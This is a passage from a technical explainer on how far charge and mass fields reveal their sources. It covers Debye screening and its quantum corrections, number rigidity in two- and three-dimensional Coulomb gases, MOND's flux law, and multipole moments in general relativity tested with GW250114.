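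Ordinary salt water does not meet these conditions. A cube one Debye length wide contains about 0.06 sodium ions in the stronger solution in the table and 0.6 in the weaker one, compared with over a billion electrons in the plasma. Debye's formula still works reasonably well for ordinary salt solutions. Alastuey attributes this to water's large dielectric constant, which keeps the energy of two neighbouring ions below $k_BT$. Exponential screening is therefore a well-supported approximation for these solutions, but it does not follow from the 1980 theorem.

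John Imbrie extended the proof to charges in irrational ratios and to particles in a uniform background of the opposite charge. Mathematicians have not fully analysed containers with insulating walls, where forces between charges at the boundary fall off only as a power of the distance. Alastuey and Martin proved that if the correlations in a classical system fall off steadily and fast enough for their integrals to converge, they must fall off faster than any power of the distance.

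Even when screening makes the correlations between particles decay exponentially, the correlation between thermal fluctuations of the electric field at two distant points falls only as $1/r^3$. At large distances, this correlation depends only on the temperature and the separation, so it contains no information about a particular charge.

### Quantum tails

Real ions and electrons obey quantum mechanics, which appears to prevent perfectly exponential screening. Alastuey and Martin showed this in 1988 and 1989, and Brydges and Martin explain it with Feynman's path integrals, which represent each particle as a fluctuating closed loop of charge. The loop is typically about $\hbar/\sqrt{mk_BT}$ in size, where $m$ is the particle's mass and $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$. If these were ordinary charged loops, every part of one would act on every part of another, and free charges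 would screen them exponentially. But in the quantum calculation, each point on one loop interacts only with the corresponding point on the other.

The difference between the two interactions falls off as $1/r^3$, as for a pair of dipoles, and the surrounding charges cannot cancel it. Alastuey gives a physical reason: the dipoles fluctuate, and the particles around them have inertia and cannot follow perfectly. The interaction averages to zero over all orientations of the loops, but its square does not. This leaves a correlation between two particles that falls off as $1/r^6$. At high temperatures, for two quantum particles in a classical plasma, it is approximately

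$$\frac{\hbar^4k^2e_a^2e_b^2}{240\,m_am_b\,(k_BT)^4\,r^6},$$

where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are their charges and $m_a$ and $m_b$ their masses. Because the charges are squared, the tail is the same for like and unlike charges. It does not let a distant observer recover the sign that screening has hidden.

Brydges and Martin estimate the distance at which such tails overtake the exponential. For sodium chloride at room temperature, it is about 60 Debye lengths, where the factor $e^{-r/\lambda}$ is already about $10^{-26}$, so Debye's formula is safe for practical purposes in salt water. In a metal, the distance may be about one screening length, although their method is not strictly valid there. By Alastuey's figures, the screening length for electrons in a simple metal is about 0.1 nanometres, shorter than the 0.2 nanometres between electrons, so the usual average-potential calculation is also doubtful.

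The calculation for two quantum charges in a classical plasma does not assume that the quantum effects are small. When all the particles are quantum mechanical, the evidence comes from series expansions. Alastuey considered this evidence strong in 2010, but no one had yet proved the result rigorously.

### Forces between neutral atoms

Quantum fluctuations also produce the van der Waals force between neutral atoms. A hydrogen atom in its lowest energy state has a spherical average charge distribution with zero total charge, so its average exterior field vanishes. Two such atoms still attract each other, with an energy proportional to $-1/R^6$ at a separation $R$ much larger than the atoms. An observer who knew all their average multipole moments, but nothing about the fluctuations, would predict no force.

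Each atom has a fluctuating dipole, and the interaction between two atoms' dipoles falls off as $1/R^3$. To first order, this interaction averages to zero because each dipole points equally often in all directions. The second-order effect depends on the square of the interaction and is always attractive. The moments of an atom's average field therefore do not determine all the forces it exerts at a distance.

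Free charges do not remove this force. For a dilute, partly ionised hydrogen gas at low temperature, Alastuey gives the energy at distances well beyond the Debye length as the usual van der Waals energy multiplied by

$$1 - c\,\frac{k_BT}{|E_H|},$$

where $c$ is a positive number and $E_H$ is the energy of the hydrogen atom's lowest state. At this level of approximation, the reduction does not depend on how many free charges there are. Brydges and Martin trace the van der Waals force and the quantum tail between individual charges to the same fluctuations. As a plasma cools and thins out, its electrons and protons combine into atoms, and the strength of the tail changes continuously into that of the van der Waals force.

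### Unexpectedly long screening in concentrated solutions

Debye's formula predicts that adding salt always shortens the screening length. At 5 moles per litre, the predicted length is about 0.14 nanometres, which is smaller than an ion. The theory cannot be accurate there, because the ions take up space. They begin to form layers of alternating charge, and the potential oscillates as it decays.

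Some experiments have found something stranger. A surface force apparatus measures the force between two charged surfaces separated by a thin film of liquid. In dilute solutions, the force decays over the Debye length. In very concentrated ones, several groups have reported a decay length that is much longer and increases as they add salt. This is called anomalous underscreening. Bui, Fairchild and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular structure breaks universality in screening behavior of electrolyte solutions*, give the proposed universal law for this measured length, $\lambda_s$, as

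$$\frac{\lambda_s}{\lambda} \sim \left(\frac{\sigma}{\lambda}\right)^3,$$

where $\lambda$ is still the length from Debye's formula and $\sigma$ is the size of an ion. The law makes $\lambda_s$ proportional to $\sigma^3/\lambda^2$. If the dielectric constant stayed the same, doubling the concentration would double the measured length, whereas Debye's formula predicts a fall of 29%.

Experimental results conflict. *Classical density functional treatment of polydisperse polarisable clusters* (2025) notes that several independent groups have seen the effect, some by other methods, but that Kumar and colleagues, using an atomic force microscope, found only short-ranged forces in concentrated solutions. *Polarisation-mediated underscreening from weakly bonded ion clusters* (2026) reports that other atomic force microscope measurements depend on the instrument's settings. Extensive simulations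 of concentrated sodium chloride do not reproduce the effect, but clusters that might explain it form in some simulations that use different models of the forces between ions.

One explanation is that many ions pair up and become neutral, which leaves fewer to screen. *Wertheim association theory for ion pairing in electrolytes* (2025) shows how to estimate the unpaired fraction as $(\lambda/\lambda_s)^2$. A screening length $\lambda_s$ ten times Debye's value $\lambda$ would mean that only 1% of the ions were free. The paper calls this approach simple and probably naive. *Polarisation-mediated underscreening* proposes instead that the field polarises clusters of ions, which adds to the repulsion between the surfaces. *Underscreening and related phenomena in concentrated electrolytes* (2026) lists further suggestions, including the flow of the liquid and a very slow approach to equilibrium,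 as in a glass.

The most recent theoretical work casts doubt on the universal law. Bui and colleagues trained neural networks on simulations and used them to calculate decay lengths for increasingly realistic model liquids. Attraction between solvent molecules created a new kind of decay, and the structure of the ions could greatly change the exponent. Some models had screening lengths as large as the measured ones, but only at higher concentrations. No single law fitted all the liquids. Bui and colleagues conclude that the apparently universal experimental results may not describe liquids in equilibrium.

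As of late 2026, the size and cause of the effect remain unsettled, so it is unclear how far a charge's field extends in a concentrated solution. Even with a longer screening length, the cloud around an ion in a conducting liquid in equilibrium would have a charge exactly equal and opposite to the ion's.

### Why gravity has no screening

Alastuey gives the basic reason in a note: all masses are positive and attract each other, so they cannot form a cancelling cloud. The Debye–Hückel calculation shows what happens instead. Fix an extra mass $M$ in a uniform gas of particles of mass $m$, with $n$ per unit volume. The particles gather where the gravitational potential $V$ is low, and the extra mass density is about $-nm^2V/k_BT$. The uniform gas also has a field of its own, which no opposite mass cancels, and the calculation has to ignore it. With the sign appropriate to gravity, the linear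 equation becomes

$$\nabla^2V = -\frac{V}{L^2}, \qquad \frac{1}{L^2} = \frac{4\pi Gnm^2}{k_BT},$$

and the solution that matches the added mass close to the origin is $-GM\cos(r/L)/r$ instead of a decaying exponential. At $r = L$, the mass inside the sphere appears to be 38% larger than $M$, whereas a screened charge appears 26% smaller at one Debye length. For hydrogen atoms at 100 kelvin, with 100 per cubic centimetre, $L$ is about 8 light-years. In a gas cloud many times larger than this, the extra mass attracts still more gas, the uniform state is unstable, and parts of the cloud can collapse to form stars.

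## Do the charges outside a region determine how much charge is inside?

Suppose an observer can see the position and sign of every ion in a salt solution except those inside an imaginary sphere. If they also knew the electric field everywhere on the sphere, they could calculate the net charge inside from the flux. Without the field, they would have to infer the charge from the ions outside, which would be impossible if the ions were scattered independently. But screening correlates the ions' positions, and in some two-dimensional systems the particles outside a region determine exactly how many are inside.

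### Why the net charge varies so little

An ion deep inside the sphere has its screening cloud inside the sphere too, and together they have no net charge. Only ions within about a Debye length of the surface, whose clouds lie partly on the other side, affect the net charge $Q$ inside. The mean square of $Q$ therefore grows with the sphere's surface area $A$ instead of its volume $V$.

The charge correlation $S(r)$ makes this precise. The mean square charge is the sum of $S$ over all pairs of points that both lie in the region. For a region much larger than the Debye length, this gives

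$$\langle Q^2\rangle \approx V\int S\,d^3r - \frac{A}{4}\int r\,S\,d^3r.$$

The first term, the volume term, counts every pair whose first point is inside, and the second, the surface term, removes the pairs whose second point is outside. The first sum rule, $\int S\,d^3r = 0$, makes the volume term zero. For a salt with $n$ ions of each sign per unit volume, Debye and Hückel's approximation gives a surface term of $n\lambda A\,e^2$, so this is the mean square charge inside. Independent ions would give $2nV e^2$.

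In the stronger salt solution of the previous section, a sphere with a radius of one micrometre contains about 500 million ions. If the ions were independent, the sphere's net charge would typically be about 22,000 elementary charges, positive or negative, but screening reduces it to about 850.

*The charge fluctuations in classical Coulomb systems* (Martin and Yalcin, 1980) shows that if correlations between the particles fall off quickly enough and the mean square charge does not grow with the volume, it must grow with the surface. When the sum rules hold, $Q/\sqrt{A}$ also follows a bell curve for large regions in two and three dimensions. In one dimension, where the boundary of an interval is two points, the charge fluctuations stop growing.

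Gauss's law leads to the same expectation, because the net charge is proportional to the flux through the surface. If the flux varies almost independently from patch to patch, the mean square of the total flux grows with the number of patches. Jancovici's *Classical Coulomb Systems* assumes screening and derives the charge fluctuations from those of the field.

### From predictions to proofs

Most rigorous work concerns a simpler system, the one-component plasma, in which identical point charges move in a fixed, uniform background of the opposite charge. Because the background is fixed, the number of particles in a region determines its net charge. In a salt solution, by contrast, ions of opposite sign can enter a region together, so the variance of the total number of ions can still grow in proportion to the volume. Mathematicians call a pattern of points hyperuniform if the variance of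 the number of points in a large ball grows more slowly than the ball's volume.

In *Rigidity of the three-dimensional hierarchical Coulomb gas* (2017), Chatterjee gave an early proof using a simplified model that divides space into boxes within boxes. He showed that the number of particles in a region varies by roughly the cube root of the total number, up to logarithmic factors, instead of the square root. "Rigidity" in the title means hyperuniformity, which does not imply that the particles outside a region determine the number inside.

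Leblé (2021), in *The two-dimensional one-component plasma is hyperuniform*, gave the first proof for the real two-dimensional plasma at every positive temperature. For a disk of radius $R$, his upper bound on the variance was only slightly smaller than $R^2$. Lachieze-Rey (2026), in *From smooth to discontinuous kernels*, lowered this bound to the predicted order, $R$, for infinite plasmas.

The surface law in three dimensions was still a conjecture when Cohen and Hernández published *A simple bound on fluctuations in the 3D Coulomb gas* (2025). They gave a new proof that, at low enough temperature, sums over $N$ particles fluctuate by at most about $N^{1/3}$ if each particle's weight varies smoothly with its position. For independent particles, the corresponding figure is $N^{1/2}$. Lachieze-Rey then showed that the variance of the number of particles in a ball of radius $R$ is at most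 of order $R^2\ln R$, provided that the infinite plasma looks statistically the same everywhere. This bound exceeds the surface law's $R^2$ only by a factor of $\ln R$.

### Number rigidity and tolerance

If the number of particles in a region fluctuates little, an outside observer can guess it well, but sometimes the particles outside determine it exactly. *Rigidity and Tolerance in point processes* (Ghosh and Peres, 2012) studied this property, now called number rigidity. A random pattern of points is number-rigid if, for every bounded region, the positions of all the points outside determine the number inside with probability 1. It is also tolerant if they determine nothing more, so that the points inside could still be in almost any arrangement.

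Any pattern with a known, finite total is trivially number-rigid, because an observer can subtract the number of points outside a region from the total. This does not explain rigidity in infinite patterns. Ghosh and Peres give the example of $n$ independent points in a disk of area $n$. As $n$ grows, the pattern approaches an infinite one in which the points outside a region are independent of those inside.

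They proved their results for two infinite patterns in the plane. The first is the Ginibre ensemble, the limiting pattern of the eigenvalues of large matrices whose entries are independent complex Gaussian random numbers. It is also a two-dimensional one-component plasma, in which the potential of a charge is proportional to $-\ln r$, at the temperature where $\beta$, the square of the charge divided by $k_BT$, equals 2. In this pattern, the points outside a region determine how many points are inside, but nothing else about them.

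The second pattern consists of the zeros of the random function

$$f(z) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{\xi_k}{\sqrt{k!}}\,z^k,$$

where the $\xi_k$ are independent complex Gaussian numbers. Here the outside zeros determine both the number of zeros inside and their centre of mass, and again nothing else.

These quantities are closely related to multipole moments. If each point in the plane carries a unit charge and $z_j$ is its position as a complex number, the two-dimensional multipole moments are the number of points and the sums $\sum z_j^l$. So even though the observer never measures a field, the points outside the region determine the monopole of the hidden points in the Ginibre ensemble, and both the monopole and the dipole in the case of the random zeros.

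### How to count hidden points

The proof uses a weight function $\Phi$ that equals 1 throughout the hidden disk and falls smoothly to zero farther out. The sum of $\Phi$ over all the points is

$$\sum_{\text{all}}\Phi = N_{\text{inside}} + \sum_{\text{outside}}\Phi.$$

The observer can calculate the last sum. They also know the average of the left-hand side, which is the density of points times the integral of $\Phi$. If the left-hand side has a very small variance, it is almost certainly close to its average, so subtracting the outside sum from that average gives a good estimate of $N_{\text{inside}}$. A sequence of weight functions for which this variance tends to zero gives the number exactly.

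In the Ginibre ensemble, the variance of such a sum is at most a constant times $\int|\nabla\Phi|^2$. Ghosh and Peres let the weight fall logarithmically between the hidden disk's radius $r_0$ and a larger radius $R$:

$$\Phi(r) = 1 - \frac{\ln(r/r_0)}{\ln(R/r_0)}, \qquad \int|\nabla\Phi|^2\,d^2x = \frac{2\pi}{\ln(R/r_0)}.$$

(They also round off the corners at the two ends.) The integral tends to zero as $R$ grows. The method fails for independent points because the variance is the density times $\int\Phi^2$, which grows without limit.

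For the random zeros, the variance is at most a constant times $\int|\nabla^2\Phi|^2$, which shrinks even faster. It shrinks fast enough that $z\Phi$ can be used as a second weight. The sum for this weight gives the total of the hidden zeros' positions, and dividing by the number of hidden zeros gives their centre of mass.

### How much a finite sample reveals

Exact recovery requires the position of every point out to infinity. For slowly varying weights in the Ginibre ensemble, the variance is $\frac{1}{4\pi}\int|\nabla\Phi|^2$, a formula Lachieze-Rey quotes from work on random matrices. With the logarithmic weight, the mean square error of an observer who sees only as far as $R$ is therefore

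$$\frac{1}{2\ln(R/r_0)}.$$

The table shows how far the observer must see to reach a given typical (root mean square) error. It assumes that the hidden disk is much larger than the spacing between points.

| Typical error in the number | Distance needed, R/r₀ | Visible points per hidden point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 54 |
| 0.25 | 3,000 | 9 million |
| 0.1 | 5 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10⁴³ |

The first few rings of points are very informative. If a disk contains 10,000 points on average, the actual number typically differs by about 7.5, compared with 100 for independent points. An observer who sees out to 7.4 times the disk's radius can reduce the uncertainty to 0.5, and rounding the estimate to the nearest whole number then gives the right count about two times in three. To be right 95% of the time, the observer needs to see out to the distance in the second row.

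Small errors in the measured positions make the estimate only slightly worse. If each coordinate has an independent error of a tenth of the typical spacing, the mean square error rises by about an eighth. Missing points matter much more. Suppose the hidden disk contains 100 points on average, and an observer who sees out to $3{,}000r_0$ misses one outside point in a thousand at random. Even after correcting for the average loss, the observer's estimate is typically off by about 80, while always guessing 100 would typically be off by only 2.4.

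### Other temperatures

A one-dimensional plasma was the first system known to be number-rigid. *Rigidity of one-dimensional point processes via optimal transport* (Dereudre and Digneaux, 2025) traces that result to a 1980 paper by Aizenman and Martin.

Leblé (2024), in *DLR equations, number-rigidity and translation-invariance for infinite-volume limit points of the 2DOCP*, extended number rigidity for the two-dimensional plasma from $\beta = 2$ to every positive temperature. He also proved that, given the points outside, the points inside behave like a finite plasma with the required number of particles in the field of the outside charges, so any arrangement of that many distinct points remains possible. Lachieze-Rey later gave another proof of number rigidity, which shows that weighted sums over the outside points are enough to recover the number inside at every temperature.

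Number rigidity is compatible with screening. In *Existence of a fluid phase for the two-dimensional one-component plasma*, Boursier and Leblé (2026) proved that for $\beta \leq 2$ correlations decay exponentially, with a decay length that is essentially the Debye length or shorter, so a small group of distant particles is almost independent of the hidden ones. But as they point out, decay of correlations concerns pairs of local measurements, while number rigidity uses the whole exterior at once. Information about the number of hidden particles is spread across the entire exterior pattern, whereas a natural latent, a formal version of a natural abstraction, must be recoverable from separate parts of a system.

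### Why three dimensions are different

A rough energy argument shows why the number of dimensions matters. Suppose an extra charge $Q$ enters the hidden region while the outside particles stay fixed. They cannot rearrange to screen the charge, so its field extends outwards through them.

In two dimensions, the field of a surplus or missing charge falls off as $1/r$, and its energy out to a distance $R$ grows as $\ln(R/r_0)$. If infinitely many outside particles stay fixed, having the wrong number of particles inside would therefore require infinite energy. Moving the centre of mass of the inside particles adds only a dipole field, which falls off as $1/r^2$ and has finite energy, so the centre of mass remains free. *Non-rigidity Properties of the Coulomb Gas* (Thoma, 2023) proved that the particles outside do not determine the centre of mass of those inside in a two-dimensional plasma.

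In three dimensions, even the field of a net charge has finite energy, at least $kQ^2/2r_0$ for a ball of radius $r_0$, so more than one number of particles inside the ball should be possible. Thoma proved that in three or more dimensions, some infinite Coulomb gases are not number-rigid. His argument covers any infinite gas that is a limit of finite ones at positive temperature, if the particles do not become too sparse far away and the confining potential meets a mild condition.

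The proof compares two ways of changing the number of particles in a ball. One moves a particle from the ball to a point next to a distant particle, and the other moves a distant particle to a point next to one in the ball. At least one of these moves raises the energy by no more than a fixed amount, however far apart the particles are. So for a large enough ball and a typical exterior, if a given number $n$ is likely, then $n-1$ or $n+1$ also has a substantial probability, and the exterior therefore doesn't determine the number. The energy bound fails in two dimensions because $-\ln r$ has no lower limit.

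In three dimensions, the outside particles still reveal a great deal about the charge inside. For the one-micrometre sphere in salt water, combining the minimum energy with Boltzmann's law gives a mean square charge of $\varepsilon k_BT r_0/k$. An observer who knew the position of every outside ion would therefore be uncertain about the charge inside by about 38 elementary charges, compared with 850 for someone who knew none of the positions. An observer who could see only as far as 10 micrometres from the centre would be uncertain by about 40, so more distant ions add very little information.

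Some three-dimensional patterns are number-rigid, however. Dereudre and Digneaux list one example, a cubic lattice with each point shifted by an independent Gaussian amount, provided the shifts are small enough. Ghosh and Peres describe a related threshold for the size of the shifts, below which an observer could tell that one point had been removed and above which they could not be certain that anything was missing.

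## Which of these results survive when the field equation is nonlinear?

Most of the results so far rely on superposition, which extends Gauss's law from one charge to many and lets an observer find a body's moments by adding those of its parts. Superposition fails in a 1984 modification of Newton's law, in general relativity, and in theories with a "chameleon" field.

### A flux law without superposition

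Stars and gas in the outer parts of galaxies orbit faster than Newton's law predicts from the visible matter. Most astronomers attribute this to unseen dark matter. Mordehai Milgrom proposed instead that gravity departs from Newton's law where accelerations are below about $a_0 = 1.2 \times 10^{-10}$ metres per second squared, an idea known as modified Newtonian dynamics, or MOND. As *Modified Newtonian Dynamics as an Alternative to Dark Matter* explains, his original formula did not conserve momentum when applied to several bodies. Jacob Bekenstein and Milgrom therefore replaced it with a field equation in 1984, in a theory called AQUAL:

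$$\nabla\cdot\left[\mu\!\left(\frac{|\nabla\Phi|}{a_0}\right)\nabla\Phi\right] = 4\pi G\rho.$$

The function $\mu(x)$ is close to 1 when $x$ is large, which gives Newton's theory, and close to $x$ when $x$ is small. Because $\mu$ depends on the field, the equation is nonlinear.

The left-hand side is still a divergence. Adding it up over a volume, with $\mathbf{g} = -\nabla\Phi$, gives

$$\oint \mu\!\left(\frac{g}{a_0}\right)\mathbf{g}\cdot d\mathbf{S} = -4\pi G M_{\text{inside}}.$$

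An observer who multiplies the field by $\mu$ before adding it up over a closed surface therefore still finds the exact mass inside. The masses of separate parts add, but their fields do not. Outside an isolated spherical body, symmetry gives $\mu g = GM/r^2$, and where $g$ is far below $a_0$ this becomes

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{GMa_0}}{r}.$$

Far from a pair of equal galaxies, the field is only 41% stronger than one of them would produce alone.

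The observer also has to use the right equation. For a galaxy of $10^{11}$ solar masses, the modified law applies beyond about 35,000 light-years, where stars orbit at about 200 kilometres per second whatever their distance. Someone who applied Newton's flux law to a sphere of ten times that radius would find about ten times the galaxy's true mass, with the excess apparently spread through the space around it. Astronomers who use Newton's law infer dark matter from such excesses and from other evidence.

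The field of an irregular body still becomes simpler with distance. Add a small correction to the spherical solution, with an angular pattern of degree $l$ and a potential that falls as $r^{-s}$. To first order, the AQUAL equation at accelerations far below $a_0$ requires

$$2s^2 = l(l+1).$$

The quadrupole part therefore falls as $r^{-1.73}$ relative to the main field, compared with $r^{-2}$ in Newton's theory. A few numbers are still enough to describe the field far from the body, but an observer can no longer calculate them by adding up contributions from the body's parts.

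For some purposes the total mass is even more informative than it is under Newton's law. *Modified Newtonian Dynamics (MOND)* (2011) reviews a relation that Milgrom derived between the motions inside a system and its gravity. For an isolated system of many small bodies that has settled into equilibrium, with accelerations far below $a_0$ throughout, the relation reduces to

$$\langle v^2\rangle = \tfrac{2}{3}\sqrt{GMa_0}.$$

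The average squared speed gives the mass without any information about the system's size or shape. Newton's theory would also require the size.

### How an external field changes the inside

In Newton's theory, a uniform external field accelerates every part of a system equally and does not affect how the parts move relative to each other. In AQUAL it does. Suppose a small system lies in an external field $g_e$ much stronger than its own. Let $\mu_e$ be the value of $\mu$ in that field, and let $L$ be the slope of $\ln\mu$ against $\ln x$ there. To first order, the system's own potential $\varphi$ obeys

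$$\nabla^2\varphi + L\,\frac{\partial^2\varphi}{\partial z^2} = \frac{4\pi G\rho}{\mu_e},$$

where $z$ runs along the external field. For a point mass the solution is

$$\varphi = -\frac{GM}{\mu_e\,r\sqrt{1+L\sin^2\theta}},$$

with $\theta$ measured from the same direction. *Modified Newtonian Dynamics (MOND)* (2025) describes the two changes: the effective gravitational constant becomes $G/\mu_e$, and the field stretches along the external one. Where both fields are far below $a_0$, $L$ is 1, and the potential at right angles to the external field is 29% weaker than along it.

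Suppose the stars in a dwarf galaxy would have accelerations of $10^{-4}a_0$ under Newton's law. AQUAL raises this to $10^{-2}a_0$ if the dwarf is isolated, but only to about $10^{-3}a_0$ in an external field of $0.1a_0$, so the external field makes gravity inside the dwarf ten times weaker. Estimating the dwarf's mass from its stars' orbits therefore requires knowing about its neighbours. The flux law avoids this problem because it uses the total field, and a uniform external field adds nothing to the weighted flux.

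According to *The modified Newtonian dynamics-MOND-and its implications for new physics*, Milgrom originally suggested the external field effect to explain why loose star clusters in the Milky Way show no sign of modified gravity. Chae, Lelli and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Modified Gravity Theories with Numerical Solutions of the External Field Effect*, looked for it in 114 galaxies. They calculated the average external field that would explain how fast the galaxies' outer parts rotate, and compared it with an estimate from the ordinary matter in the surrounding universe. The two agreed for AQUAL, while a rival version of MOND required a somewhat stronger field. This favours AQUAL over its rival but does not rule out dark matter.

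In *An alternative to the dark matter paradigm*, Bekenstein explains that the centre of mass of a group of particles follows the surrounding field however strong the fields inside the group are. A star can therefore orbit a galaxy as a single mass, even though gravity is Newtonian inside the star and not in the galaxy's outskirts. *Conservation Principles in AQUAL* (2024) argues that total momentum is conserved only if the gravitational field carries some of it, so the momenta of the bodies alone need not add up to a constant.

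### Mass in general relativity

In general relativity, gravity is the curvature of spacetime, and energy of every kind produces it. Physicists cannot find a system's total mass by adding up a density, because the gravitational field contributes energy that has no definite location. They define the mass by how the geometry of space approaches flatness very far away. Corvino and Schoen, in *On the Asymptotics for the Vacuum Einstein Constraint Equations*, give the formula, in units where $G$ and $c$ are 1:

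$$M = \frac{1}{16\pi}\lim_{R\to\infty}\oint_{|\mathbf{x}|=R}\sum_{i,j}\left(\partial_i g_{ij} - \partial_j g_{ii}\right)\nu^j\,dS.$$

Here $g_{ij}$ is the metric, which gives the distances between nearby points, and $\nu$ is the outward normal. The formula resembles Gauss's law, but the integral over a finite surface generally depends on the surface, even in empty space. Only the limit at infinity gives the mass.

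The main part of Newton's shell theorem still holds, because by Birkhoff's theorem the field outside any spherical body depends only on its mass.

Two black holes at rest show why masses do not add. If the metric at that moment is $u^4$ times the flat one, Einstein's equations require $u$ to obey Laplace's equation. One solution is

$$u = 1 + \frac{\alpha_1}{r_1} + \frac{\alpha_2}{r_2},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the distances from the two holes. The mass at infinity is $2(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)$. But the geometry near the first hole gives it a mass of $2\alpha_1(1+\alpha_2/d)$, where $d$ is the separation, and the second hole has a similar correction. The separate masses therefore exceed the total by $4\alpha_1\alpha_2/d$. When the holes are far apart, this is close to $Gm_1m_2/c^2d$, the Newtonian binding energy divided by $c^2$. For equal holes separated by 100 times $Gm/c^2$, the whole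 has about 0.5% less mass than the parts.

Gravitational binding energy lowers the Earth's mass by about 4 parts in $10^{10}$, if we treat the Earth as a uniform ball. For a neutron star, a collapsed star with more than the Sun's mass in a ball about 24 kilometres across, the reduction is roughly 10%.

A much more violent event produced the gravitational-wave signal GW250114, which the two LIGO detectors in the United States picked up on 14 January 2025. Black holes of 33.6 and 32.2 solar masses merged into one of 62.7 (Abac, Abouelfettouh and colleagues, 2025, *GW250114*). The missing 3.1 solar masses, nearly 5% of the total, left as gravitational waves.

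Hawking's area law limits how much mass black holes can lose by merging, because the total area of their horizons (the surfaces from which nothing can escape) cannot decrease. For holes without spin, area is proportional to the square of mass, so two holes of equal mass can lose at most 29% of their total mass. If the original holes in the merger GW250114 were not spinning, the final area was about 57% larger than their combined area. Abac and colleagues confirmed an increase at 4.4 standard deviations without using the loudest part of the signal.

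### Moments in curved space

A list of moments still describes the exterior field in general relativity, if the field does not change with time. The definition uses a trick that also works in ordinary electrostatics. Substitute $s = 1/r$ into the multipole expansion, and divide the potential by $s$:

$$\frac{V}{s} = k\sum_{l=0}^{\infty}M_l(\mathbf{n})\,s^l.$$

This is a power series around $s = 0$, an ordinary point that now represents infinity, and the derivatives there give the moments. Robert Geroch used a similar transformation for curved space in 1970, adding terms that make the moments independent of the choice of coordinates, and R. O. Hansen extended it to rotating bodies. *Multipole moments in stationary spacetimes* (2024) explains that these moments describe the full nonlinear field, not just a weak-field approximation.

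A body now has two lists of moments, the mass moments $M_l$ and the angular-momentum moments $S_l$, because moving mass has a gravitational effect of its own, much as moving charge produces magnetism. *Calculation of multipole moments of axistationary electrovacuum spacetimes* (2020) notes that two unchanging fields with the same moments must agree at least near infinity, so the full lists still summarise the field there without loss. But observers cannot calculate a system's moments by adding up those of its parts. Two separate bodies would usually fall towards each other, so the moments generally describe a single object or a system that has already settled down.

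### Two numbers for a black hole

An ordinary planet may need infinitely many moments. According to the no-hair theorem, an isolated black hole that has settled down needs only its mass and spin (and its electric charge, which is expected to be negligible for real black holes). Roy Kerr found the solution for a rotating hole in 1963, and its moments are

$$M_l + iS_l = M(ia)^l,$$

where $a$ is the angular momentum divided by the mass, in units where $G$ and $c$ are 1. Multiplying out gives $M_0 = M$, $S_1 = Ma$, $M_2 = -Ma^2$, $S_3 = -Ma^3$ and $M_4 = Ma^4$. The remaining moments up to degree 4 are zero. For the black hole left by GW250114, $a$ is about 63 kilometres, and this number and the mass fix the quadrupole and everything beyond it.

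The theorem applies only once the black hole has reached equilibrium. A newly merged hole is lopsided, and it loses the extra structure by emitting gravitational waves and absorbing some of the disturbance. The theorem also depends on Einstein's equations and a horizon. *Schwarzschild and Kerr Solutions of Einstein's Field Equation* (2015) notes that only very special arrangements of matter could produce the Kerr field without a black hole. Abac and colleagues add that physicists had not yet proved two closely connected conjectures, that rotating black holes are stable and that horizons always hide singularities.

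### Testing the theorem with GW250114

A disturbed black hole emits gravitational waves that contain several oscillations, or modes. The theorem implies that the hole's mass and spin determine the frequency and decay rate of each mode. One mode is therefore enough to calculate the mass and spin, and a second mode provides a check.

GW250114 was the clearest signal recorded up to then, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 80, compared with 26 for the first detection in 2015. Abac and colleagues measured the main mode at 247 hertz and found that its amplitude fell by a factor of $e$ about every 4.5 milliseconds. In the data starting two milliseconds after the peak, they also detected an overtone at 4.1 standard deviations. The overtone has nearly the same frequency as the main mode but decays about three times faster. When they let its frequency differ from Kerr's prediction, the measured value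 agreed with the prediction to within about 30%. The overtone's decay rate was too uncertain for a second check.

A companion paper, *Black Hole Spectroscopy and Tests of General Relativity with GW250114* (LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations, 2025), obtained tighter limits by fitting the whole signal. The main mode's frequency was 2% ± 2% above the prediction. The paper also set the first limit on a mode with roughly twice that frequency, which agreed with the prediction to within a few tens of per cent. The two modes gave consistent values for the mass and spin. This analysis assumes that general relativity is correct up to the merger, so it is a less independent test than the one that uses only the ringing.

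Isi, Giesler and Farr (2019), in *Testing the no-hair theorem with GW150914*, had already reported agreement at about the 10% level for the 2015 signal. This is tighter than 30%, but it relied on data from close to the peak, where physicists disagree about whether a sum of simple modes describes the signal accurately. *Black hole spectroscopy* (2025) counts the GW250114 result as the first spectroscopic test of whether a merger leaves a Kerr black hole. These tests check whether two numbers determine how the hole rings, which is another consequence of the same theorem. None of them measures the quadrupole directly.

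### Neutron stars nearly follow a similar rule

Kent Yagi and Nicolás Yunes found that three properties of a neutron star are closely related: its moment of inertia, the quadrupole caused by its rotation, and its Love number, which measures how much a companion's gravity deforms it. *Love numbers of black holes and compact objects* (Rodríguez, Santoni and Solomon, 2026) reports that these relations hold to within a few per cent for a wide range of realistic models of the matter inside the star. Without this evidence, one might expect the moments of neutron stars to vary as freely as those of planets, because a neutron star has no horizon and physicists are unsure how matter behaves at the densities inside it.

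Under Newton's law, an observer cannot determine a body's moment of inertia from its outside field alone. For a neutron star, an observer who knows the mass, spin and quadrupole can estimate the moment of inertia, because the star's matter has settled into an equilibrium that rules out a hollow shell.

Higher moments follow similar rules, but less accurately. According to *Neutron Stars* (2022), the mass, spin and quadrupole determine $S_3$ to about 4% and $M_4$ to about 10%. Physicists call these "three-hair" relations, by analogy with the no-hair theorem.

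A strong magnetic field can break the I-Love-Q relations because it also changes the star's shape. Haskell, Ciolfi and colleagues (2013), in *On the universality of I-Love-Q relations in magnetized neutron stars*, found that the relation between the moment of inertia and the quadrupole depends on the arrangement of the magnetic field and, for a realistic twisted field, also on the star's matter. They warn against using the relations for stars with rotation periods above about 10 seconds and fields above about $10^{12}$ gauss. Rodríguez and colleagues note that no one has found a fundamental explanation for the relations in terms of symmetry.

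### When internal structure affects an orbit

Two compact bodies orbiting each other behave almost exactly like point masses, even in general relativity. A Newtonian estimate shows why. Take two bodies of mass $m$ and radius $R$ at a separation $r$. Each raises a tide on the other, with a quadrupole of about $mR^5/r^3$. The energy of this quadrupole in the companion's field is about $Gm^2R^5/r^6$, which is smaller than the main gravitational energy $Gm^2/r$ by

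$$\left(\frac{R}{r}\right)^5.$$

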